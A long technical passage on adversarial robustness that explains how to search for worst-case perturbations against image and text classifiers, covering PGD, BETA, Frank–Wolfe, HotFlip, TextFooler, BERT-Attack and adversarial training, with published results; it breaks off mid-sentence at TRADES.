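In the one-dimensional example, PGD with α = 0.25 goes from 0 to the maximum in one step and stays there because the gradient is zero. From 0.6, it moves to 0.35, then to 0.10, then back to 0.35, and keeps jumping over the maximum. The best value it reaches is 0.105. Smaller steps would get closer, and so would steps that shrink during the search. But if the steps are too small, the search may stop before it has crossed the set. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel by up to 20/255, which is enough to cross its whole allowed range.

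The random start helps when the loss is flat or its gradient is misleading at the original image, and restarts help when the loss has several local maxima within the set of allowed changes. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a harmful change to a given image, ten independent runs have about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

To test how much restarts matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, on networks with and without adversarial training. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that a few isolated maxima with far higher loss could still exist. Even 100,000 starts cover little of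 a space with thousands of dimensions.

The experiments measured cross-entropy loss, the usual choice. A search can raise cross-entropy very effectively and still miss a change that flips the predicted label.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is high whenever p is low, even if every wrong label has a lower probability. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) uses this to show that maximising cross-entropy can miss a change that makes the classifier wrong. Suppose there are ten labels, and one allowed change gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A second allowed change gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label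 0.51. The classifier is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would return the first change, and the image would wrongly appear robust.

The alternative is to maximise the negative margin, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one:

$$M(\delta) = \max_{j \ne y}\; \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here f_j is the score for label j before the classifier turns scores into probabilities. In the example, M is −0.095 for the first change and +0.040 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as worse. Robey proves that if the maximum of M over the set is positive, the change that attains it flips the label, and if the maximum is negative, no allowed change does. With only two labels, maximizing cross-entropy gives the same result as maximizing M, because cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^M), which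 rises with M.

Robey's attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong label j. Each search starts at a random point and repeatedly raises the margin f_j − f_y, projecting after every step. It uses a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each pixel. BETA then returns the perturbation with the largest margin. Searching each label separately avoids the kinks that arise when the leading wrong label changes mid-search. The proof applies to the true maximum, but BETA's searches can stop at local maxima.

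The thesis chapter on BETA first appeared as *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). The paper compared BETA with AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers then available. BETA used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. The robust accuracies measured with BETA were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher, so BETA missed very few of the images that AutoAttack could cause the classifiers to misclassify.

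Counting steps makes BETA look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each step needs a gradient for every wrong label. Thirty steps on CIFAR-10 take 270 gradients, and on ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, they would take almost 30,000. One of AutoAttack's components, a version of PGD that targets chosen wrong labels, did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine classifiers and tied on the ninth, also with 30 steps and one start. BETA's advantage is that it needs no special rules for restarts or step sizes.

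The same paper has results for a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. At its best point in training, the network's robust accuracy was 46.7% against ten steps of PGD, 45.9% against 40 steps and 43.6% against ten steps of BETA. Quadrupling the number of steps found fewer new errors than changing the objective and searching each label separately. At the end of training, however, accuracy was 39.5% against 40-step PGD and 40.2% against BETA. Each search misses some errors that the other finds, which is a good reason to test with several.

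### Frank–Wolfe steps

Projection means finding the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget, this is just clipping, but it is harder for other sets. With an L1 budget, for example, the point must stay within a limit on the total change and have every pixel between 0 and 1.

The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. At each step it finds the point s in the set that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way there:

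$$x_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,x_t + \gamma_t\, s_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_t \le 1$$

If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every straight line between two of its points, the new image is automatically allowed.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use this for their L1 attack. To find s, they go through the pixel values in order of gradient size, largest first, and push each to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the budget runs out. For an image with three values, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), a gradient of (3, 2, −1) and a budget of 1, raising the first value to 1 uses 0.8 of the budget and raising the second to 1 uses 0.1. That leaves 0.1 for lowering the third, so s is (1, 1, 0.4). They set γ to 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, which makes the final image the average of all the points s.

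Kazemi and colleagues gained more from the Frank–Wolfe method because their set limits the sum of a matrix's singular values. Projecting onto that set takes a full singular value decomposition at every step, while a Frank–Wolfe step needs only the pair of singular vectors with the largest singular value, which a fast iterative method can compute. The product of these two vectors is one simple pattern, and after five steps the perturbation is a blend of at most five such patterns, which gives it its blur-like structure. Their search doesn't enforce the limits on pixel values until the end, when it clips the image to between 0 and 1. They concede that this gives up the guarantee of convergence.

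Clipping a perturbation only after the search ends can make an attack much weaker. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single value to three L1 attacks. Attack success was up to 88 percentage points higher when they enforced the cap by projecting during the search than when they clipped the finished perturbation. Clipping removes part of the change when it is too late for the search to redistribute it to other values.

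Their work also shows that projection for L1 budgets is no longer much of an obstacle. The projection subtracts the same number λ from the size of every proposed change, sets any negative result to zero, and clips the rest to their allowed ranges. A one-dimensional search finds the λ that uses up the budget exactly. Frank–Wolfe keeps its advantage for sets like Kazemi and colleagues', where projection is still slow.

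### Warps, rotations and patches

For a structured perturbation x′ = T(x; φ), the attacker searches over the settings φ. If the image changes smoothly with φ, backpropagating through T gives the gradient with respect to φ, and PGD works as before. Projection stays easy because φ usually lies in a simple set, even though the images T can produce may form a very irregular one.

Kang and colleagues' elastic attack, adapted from an earlier one by Xiao and colleagues, uses gradients to search for the worst warp. For a 224-by-224 image, it must choose about 100,000 displacement values, two for each pixel. The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest colours. The weights change gradually as the position moves, which makes it possible to compute a gradient. Without smoothing, the search could move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions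 and break up the picture. The attack therefore optimises a raw field of displacements, each limited to ε, and blurs it with a 25-by-25 Gaussian filter before warping the image, so that neighbouring pixels move almost together. Kang and colleagues found this attack harder to optimise than their others and used 30 steps for it in training, compared with ten for the rest.

A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so researchers have tended to use brute force. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 combinations. The attacker runs the classifier on each one and keeps the worst. This search uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect it, and it cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. It can miss a narrow range of bad angles between two grid points, but searching a finer grid around the worst results would help to find them.

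Random sampling is also a reasonable search when there are so few settings. If 5% of the allowed rotations and shifts fool the classifier, 100 random draws have a 99% chance of finding one that does. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels tend to cancel out, but this is unlikely with only the three numbers that set the rotation and shift.

A patch attack combines both kinds of search. For a fixed location, PGD can optimise the pixels inside the patch, which only have to stay between 0 and 1. The location is a discrete choice with no useful gradient. A 50-by-50 patch fits into a 224-by-224 image in 30,625 places, far too many for a full PGD run at each. A faster procedure slides a plain grey patch over a coarse grid of places, picks the one where the loss is highest and optimises the pattern only there. This finds the place where covering part of the image does the most harm,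 but an optimised pattern might do more harm somewhere else. Running PGD at the few places with the highest loss reduces that risk.

### One perturbation for many images

An attacker who must use the same δ on every image maximises the average loss over a collection of n images:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

For each small batch of images, the search averages the gradients with respect to the shared δ, takes a step and projects δ back into the allowed set. Directions that raise the loss on many images add up, while those that raise it on only a few tend to cancel. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a few images that the classifier already gets badly wrong can dominate the average. The search then increases the loss on those images instead of causing new errors. Capping each image's loss prevents this.

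Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) used a search of this kind in *Universal Adversarial Training* to cut the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%, finding the perturbation 13 times faster than the standard method of the time. The search is slower than an attack on one image, but the attacker runs it only once and can then add the result to new images without running the classifier. The shared δ can do no more damage to any one image than that image's own worst-case perturbation, so withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness to individual attacks.

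### JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise

Kang and colleagues designed four more attacks in which gradient search sets the parameters of an image effect.

The JPEG attack works on the numbers that a compressed file stores. JPEG cuts an image into small squares and describes each as a sum of wave patterns. The attack applies PGD to the strengths of these patterns, with an L∞ budget, then decodes the result into pixels. Changing one strength alters a whole square. Compression also rounds the strengths. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so Kang and colleagues used a differentiable version of the process from Shin and Song.

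Simulated fog normally comes from the diamond-square algorithm, used in graphics for clouds and landscapes. It fills in a grid from coarse to fine, setting each new point to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset. The fog attack optimises parameters of this algorithm instead of choosing them randomly. The snow attack scatters flakes at random positions, then optimises their brightness and falling direction. Gabor noise consists of many small striped blobs, and the attack adjusts properties such as the angle of the stripes.

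Kang and colleagues compared random and optimised versions of the same four effects. Random versions hardly affected the classifier's output, while optimised ones produced confident errors. In the snow example, the optimised flakes were fainter than the random ones but disrupted the classifier more, so the errors did not come from hiding more of the picture. The comparison consists of example images, without accuracy figures.

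A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expands the collection to 19 attacks, all of which run PGD on the parameters of an effect. One overlays rings like the grain of wood, and another makes some blocks of the image coarser than others. Accuracy, averaged over all the tested classifiers and eight main attacks, kept falling as the number of optimisation steps rose. Without optimisation, the effects did moderate damage, similar to that of ordinary image corruptions. The earlier version had called this damage minimal, so the size of the gap between optimised and unoptimised effects depends on the effect and its strength, but both versions find a large gap.

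### The cost of each search

The table counts passes through the classifier for one image, using typical settings or the examples above. A backward pass takes somewhat more computation than a forward pass.

| Search | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, as in training | 10 steps, one start | 10 | 10 |
| PGD, as in testing | 40 steps, five starts | 200 | 200 |
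| BETA | 30 steps, ten labels | 270 | 270 |
| Frank–Wolfe, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow or Gabor | 200 steps | 200 | 200 |
| Rotation and shift | grid of 775 | 775 | 0 |
| Patch | 49 places, then 40 steps | 89 | 40 |
| Shared perturbation | ten rounds through the collection | 10 per image in the collection, none for new images | the same |

Rendering the effect takes extra computation, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe the overhead of their attacks relative to plain PGD as minimal. Kang and colleagues used the 200 steps in the table for testing. They aimed each attack at one wrong label chosen at random from the 99 available, which takes far less computation than BETA's search over every label. The random choice also makes the test easier to pass, because the chosen label is rarely the one closest to the image.

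### Signs of a failed search

Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so accuracy under a proper worst-case search cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* reports that a network trained on FGSM classified 75.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 94.2% of images that FGSM had changed, so FGSM was not finding the worst changes. Ten steps of PGD lowered the network's accuracy to 1.5%. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains how this form of gradient masking can happen. Training may shrink the gradient at the training images while the loss curves sharply just beside them, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM meaningless.

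More computation should never make an attack weaker either. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the same paper reports 42.3% accuracy after ten steps of PGD and 42.9% after 40. The difference is small, but the longer search evidently missed some errors that the shorter one found. Kang and colleagues checked their attacks by comparing 50 steps with 200 and saw only minor differences. This suggests the searches had levelled off, though possibly below the true maximum.

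A larger perturbation set should not make an attack weaker, since it contains every change in the smaller one. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues found that current attacks can violate this rule. On an ImageNet classifier, an L1 attack succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap on individual pixel values and on 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation that worked under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed successful changes to at least 3.7% of the images. The classifier was therefore less robust than the standard uncapped test indicated.

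## Finding the worst change to a text

Each word in a text can only be kept, deleted or replaced, so a search for the worst change chooses among a finite number of edits. It usually tries edits on the classifier and keeps the most damaging ones, and it can use gradients to choose which edits to try. Some searches used in training instead change the numbers that represent the words, without producing a readable text.

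### Why a gradient step rarely lands on a word

A text classifier first looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary token. The computation after the lookup is continuous, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding. PGD could follow this gradient, but it would almost always end at a vector that matches no row of the table and so corresponds to no token.

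Rounding to the nearest row doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "film" has the embedding (0, 0) and its nearest neighbour, "movie", has (1, 0). A step of 0.3 towards "movie" ends at a point still closest to "film", so rounding undoes it. Only a step longer than 0.5 changes the word, and over that distance the linear estimate of the loss may be wrong. If the gradient points in another direction, the nearest row may belong to an unrelated word.

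A PGD step also moves every embedding at once. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that people may not notice small changes to all the pixels of an image, but they notice when every word in a sentence is replaced by a near neighbour.

### Five options for each of 20 words

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack on a text model into four parts. A transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints rule out some edits, such as those that change a word's part of speech. A goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded, which for a classifier usually means any wrong label. A search method determines which edits to try and in what order. The transformation and constraints together define the perturbation set. The TextAttack software rebuilds 16 published attacks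 from these parts, and half of them use the same greedy search, which ranks words by importance.

Suppose each of 20 words in a review can be kept or replaced with one of four alternatives. This gives 5²⁰ versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A classifier that processes a thousand texts per second would take about 3,000 years to label them all.

The greedy search needs about 100 queries, where a query is one run of the classifier on one text. It first deletes each of the 20 words in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls, which takes 20 queries. It then goes through the words in order, starting with the one that caused the largest drop, tries four replacements for each, and keeps the best one if it lowers that probability. This takes at most 80 more queries, because the search stops as soon as the label flips.

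Greedy search can miss two swaps that are harmful only together. Suppose the correct label has a score of 1, and the classifier makes an error if the score falls below 0. Swap A alone raises the score to 1.1, and so does swap B, but both together lower it to −0.5. Greedy search rejects each swap because it raises the score, so it never tests the pair. Testing every pair of swaps would take 3,040 queries, and testing every set of three would take 72,960.

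Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination of word swaps is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always succeeds. They also give a condition under which greedy search works well. Let f(S) be the highest probability of the attacker's chosen label when only the words in the set S may change. The condition is that f is submodular, meaning that adding a word to a set never raises f by more than adding the same word to a smaller set inside it. When this holds, a greedy search that tests every remaining swap in each round reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value.

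Swaps A and B break this condition because neither gains anything alone. Even when the condition holds, 63% may not be enough. If the best combination would give the wrong label a probability of 0.7, the guaranteed probability is only 0.44, too low to flip a two-label classifier. Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks, a convolutional one without dropout or softmax layers and a recurrent one with a one-dimensional hidden state. Their proofs do not cover models such as BERT.

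### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to compare swaps between real tokens. Replacing token a with token b at position i moves the embedding there from v_a to v_b. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; (v_b - v_a)^\top g_i$$

For example, if v_a is (0, 0) and g_i is (2, −1), the estimated effect is 1.5 for a replacement at (1, 0.5) and 0 for one at (−0.5, −1). One forward and one backward pass provide the gradients for every position, and multiplication then scores every possible swap. HotFlip treats inserting or deleting a letter as a series of swaps, because the letters after it shift by one place.

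To make several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps the b most promising texts after each change and extends all of them. For r changes, this takes about br forward and br backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would take about brL|V| forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| symbols. With a beam of 10, five changes, 200 characters and 70 symbols, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while exact testing needs about 700,000 forward passes.

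Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-level news classifier. By changing at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. This kind of classifier computes a word's embedding from its characters, so one typo can change the embedding a lot. For example, after "past" was changed to "pas!t", the word with the nearest embedding was "pasturing".

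HotFlip did much worse with whole words. On film reviews, it found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to their strict constraints, including a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the old and new words. The estimate may also be less reliable for words. Lei and colleagues note that synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, while the gradient describes the loss only close to the original word. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use gradient attacks on text classifiers. *Breaking BERT* (2025), for instance, targets a model that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts.

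### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a greedy search that ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. It skips very common words such as "the". For each remaining word, in order of rank, it takes up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It drops those with a different part of speech and those that change the embedding of the whole sentence too much. If any candidate left flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and continues with the next word.

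On film reviews with an average of 20 words, TextFooler used 166 queries per review and cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On news articles with an average of 885 words, it used 4,403 queries per article. When the researchers replaced the same share of words in the film reviews but chose them at random instead of by the ranking, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the check on sentence similarity lowered accuracy to 6.2% with 131 queries per review, but the new texts were less similar to the originals.

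TextFooler's typical errors come from choosing replacement words without regard to context. In one example, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacements from BERT, a language model whose predictions depend on the context. It ranks the words by hiding each one in turn and measuring how much the score of the correct label falls. It then runs BERT on the complete text and takes the most likely tokens at each position as candidates. The original word stays visible because the candidates might otherwise be unrelated to it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

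One pass of BERT produces the candidate replacements for the entire text. Rare words complicate this because BERT splits them into pieces. If a word has three pieces with ten candidates each, it has 1,000 possible replacements, which BERT-Attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns them.

On long film reviews from IMDB, BERT-Attack used 454 queries and 16 seconds per review, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly more, to 11.4% compared with 13.6%. Because BERT can propose antonyms, Li and colleagues filter out known ones when they attack sentiment classifiers, but they concede that some candidates are still opposites or unrelated words.

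Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, combine BERT's proposals with gradients. Their Geometry Attack works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that represents the whole text. This gives the direction in which the text should move.
2. Choose the word whose embedding has the longest gradient.
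3. Ask BERT for replacements, and drop those with a cosine similarity below 0.5 to the original word.
4. Run the model on each remaining version, and keep the one whose text vector moves furthest in the desired direction.
5. Repeat these steps for a fixed number of iterations.

The attack can process many texts in parallel, so Meng and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples for every training batch. They found TextFooler and two similar attacks too slow for this.

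### Beam search and genetic search

Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1. A wider beam can find the pair of swaps A and B if it keeps one of them after the first round. With a width of 8 and 80 possible first swaps, it keeps A if no more than seven others score higher. A alone makes the text slightly easier to classify, so the search may well drop it.

A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 copies of the original, each with one word replaced. The search picks the word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, then picks the replacement that most increases the probability of the target label. To make the next generation, it repeatedly draws two parents at random, favouring the more damaging texts. A child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, then has another word replaced. If one parent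 contains swap A and the other contains swap B, the child has a one in four chance of getting both.

This search fooled a sentiment classifier on 97% of reviews within 20 generations, while a greedy version succeeded on 52%. But the greedy version also picked its words at random, without the ranking that makes TextFooler effective. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic search, but the two attacks had different constraints, so this comparison doesn't show whether genetic or greedy search is better either.

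*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares search methods using the same candidates and constraints for each. One of them is particle swarm search, which also keeps a population but crosses each text with its own best earlier version and with the best text found so far. The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements taken either from neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings or from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

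| Search | Success, embeddings | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, all swaps tested each round | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The choice of candidates and constraints affects success far more than the choice of search. With HowNet, even the weakest search in the table succeeds almost twice as often as the strongest does with the embeddings. An attack paper that introduces a new search together with a looser perturbation set can therefore easily credit the search with gains that come from the looser set.

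Across all of Yoo and colleagues' experiments, particle swarm search had a success rate only 1.2% higher on average than the wide beam, but it needed 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one extreme case. The genetic search beat the wide beam in one of 15 settings, although it used more queries in 11. The small gap between greedy and wider searches suggests that pairs like A and B are not the main obstacle in practice, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT. But all of these searches may miss the same combinations, so a much worse text could exist that none of them found.

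Wider searches also change fewer words, which leaves fewer chances to alter the meaning. With the embedding neighbours, beam search changed 3.2% of the words in a Yelp review, while the ranked greedy search changed 6.9%. Beam search is still used, for example in BeamAttack, the 2025 attack on misinformation classifiers.

### Tokens added to any text

An attacker who can add words to a text doesn't need to replace existing words with synonyms. A suffix attack leaves the original text unchanged and searches for a few tokens to add at the end. A prefix attack does the same at the start. With three added tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 2.7 × 10¹³ possible strings.

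The usual search starts with arbitrary tokens and replaces them one position at a time. At each position, it uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist tokens from the whole vocabulary, runs the classifier with each shortlisted token in place, and keeps the best one. To find a single string that works on many texts, the search averages the gradients over a batch, as is done to find a perturbation shared between images.

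Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared ways of choosing three words to put in front of film reviews. Each figure is the share of reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly:

| How the words were chosen | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No added words | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Gradient step, then nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
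| Obvious words picked by hand | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Random words, keeping the most harmful | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient estimates for real words | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Stepping through embedding space and rounding to the nearest word did much worse than testing random words. Random search works well here because many words push a sentiment classifier towards one label, and with only three places to fill, random draws can find an effective combination. A gradient estimate is useful for ranking real words, but on positive reviews it did only slightly better than random search.

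The most effective string against positive reviews was "sucks lifeless lifeless". Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted strings that read more naturally, so they allowed only common sequences of parts of speech and penalised strings to which the language model GPT-2 gave a low probability. With a beam of width 5, this produced phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy on positive reviews fell as low as 4%. But a reader could reasonably take that phrase as part of the reviewer's opinion, so some of these errors may not be errors. An attack phrase is better evidence of a weakness if it doesn't affect the correct label.

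### Steps in embedding space

A search used for training can skip the last step of finding real words. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) join all the embeddings of a text into one long vector and take a single gradient step of length ε, as for an image with an L2 budget. They first rescale the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because otherwise the model could make the same ε less disruptive by learning larger embeddings. A variant maximises the change in the model's predicted probabilities instead of the loss, so it also works on unlabelled text.

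Miyato and colleagues intended their method to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They do not present it as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings match no word and they assume that an attacker has no access to the embedding layer.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single step with K steps of PGD. Each backward pass gives the gradient for the perturbation and, with almost no extra computation, the gradient for the model's weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K steps, then updates the model once. Many language models use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units. FreeLB keeps the same selection for all K steps, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

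The perturbation set is a ball in which every word can move slightly in any direction, and two copies of the same word can move differently. No edit to real text could make such changes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits real text, but this is true only if the ball contains every allowed edit. Suppose each synonym is at distance 1 from the original word. Swapping m words then moves the joined vector of word embeddings by √m, so a ball of radius 1 allows only one swap, although it also allows every word in a 20-word text to move by 0.22. A classifier could withstand every change in this ball and still fail when someone swaps two words.

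### Mixtures of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, build the perturbation set from the synonyms themselves. Their method, ASCC, represents each word as a weighted average of its T options, including the original:

$$\hat v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}=1$$

Here v_ij is the embedding of option j for word i, and w_ij is its weight. The possible averages form the convex hull of the options, the smallest convex set that contains them all. ASCC computes the weights with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so a standard optimiser can adjust the numbers without any projection.

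If a word lies at (0, 0) and its two synonyms lie at (2, 0) and (0, 2), their convex hull is a triangle with an area of 2. The smallest box around the three points, the shape used to compute interval bounds, has an area of 4 and includes (2, 2), which no mixture of the three words can produce. A disc centered on the original word needs an area of about 12.6 to reach both synonyms. The differences in volume are far greater in embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

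The hull still contains points that are not words, such as a vector halfway between "good" and "terrific". If the loss is a convex function of the embeddings, it is highest at a corner of the hull, where every word is real. A neural network's loss need not be convex, so it can be highest at a point that matches no real text. Suppose the loss rises by 4w(1 − w) as a word moves from one option (w = 0) to another (w = 1). Neither word raises the loss, but an equal mixture of the two raises it by 1. The search would then report an increase in loss that no real substitution can cause.

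ASCC discourages such mixtures by subtracting a penalty, α times the entropy of the weights:

$$H(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 for a single word and 0.69 for an even mixture of two. In the example, a real word becomes the better choice once α exceeds 1.44. But a gradient search that starts at the even mixture can stay there until α exceeds 2, because the mixture remains a local maximum. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will return a real word, even when one is the better choice.

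### Access, cost and typical failures

An attacker who sees only the final label cannot tell whether a word swap has brought the text closer to an error. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore causes an error first and refines the text afterwards. The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one by one, until the label flips. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and uses a genetic search to improve the result. If the random synonyms never flip the label, the attack cannot proceed.

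The table compares the main searches. The query counts are upper limits for the review with 20 words and four replacements for each word, and the genetic search uses 60 texts and 20 generations.

| Search | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | weights | one forward and one backward pass per change, times the beam width | the estimate is wrong for distant words |
| TextFooler, BERT-Attack | probabilities | about 100 queries | misses swaps that work only together; picks words with the wrong sense or the opposite meaning |
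| Beam, width 8 | probabilities | about 6,200 queries | drops swaps that help only later |
| Genetic | probabilities | about 4,800 queries | uses up the query limit; results vary between runs |
| Label-only search | labels | depends on the random start | finds no starting point |
| Added tokens | weights, for the gradient version | one backward pass per shortlist, plus a query for each token on it | the string is gibberish or changes the meaning |
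| Embedding steps | weights | one forward and one backward pass per step | ends at no real word; a small ball leaves out real swaps |
| Mixtures of synonyms | weights, and a synonym list | one forward and one backward pass per step | ends between words |

Comparisons of defences usually limit the search. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) allowed at most 50 synonyms per word and changes to at most 30% of the words in short news items, or 10% in long film reviews. They capped the number of queries at 50 times the number of words, which is 2,200 for a typical news item. They tested defences only with greedy attacks, because genetic and particle swarm searches did poorly under this cap in preliminary tests. One of the greedy attacks, TextFooler, needed an average of just 317 queries per news item to cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%.

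## Training image classifiers on worst-case pixel changes

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training with PGD to reach 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Larger networks and far more training images have since raised the best result to about 75%.

### The training loop and its cost

Adversarial training with PGD repeats six steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
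2. Start each image's perturbation δ at a random point in the perturbation set.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K PGD steps on each δ to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images x + δ, using the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a short step against it.
6. Discard the perturbations, which may do no harm to the updated network, and take the next batch.

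Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass, so K steps add K of each to every update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this compute in forward passes. An ordinary update takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A search step takes about two, because its backward pass does not compute gradients for the weights. An update with ten search steps therefore takes about 23, nearly eight times as much compute as an ordinary update, while an update with one step takes about five.

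Bartoldson and colleagues use settings typical of recent work on CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255 and batches of 1,024 or 2,048 images. They also use label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct label from 100% to about 90%, and keep a running average of the weights.

### Attacked images alone, or TRADES

The loop above trains only on attacked images. The main alternative, TRADES, also uses the unaltered ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) derives it by splitting the robust error, which is the error under attack, into the sum of two parts. The natural error comes from images that are misclassified even without an attack. The boundary error comes from images that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

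A toy example shows how accuracy on unaltered inputs can conflict with robustness. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows this pattern is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push every input over a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

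TRADES has a separate term for each kind of error. Its usual form for more than two labels is

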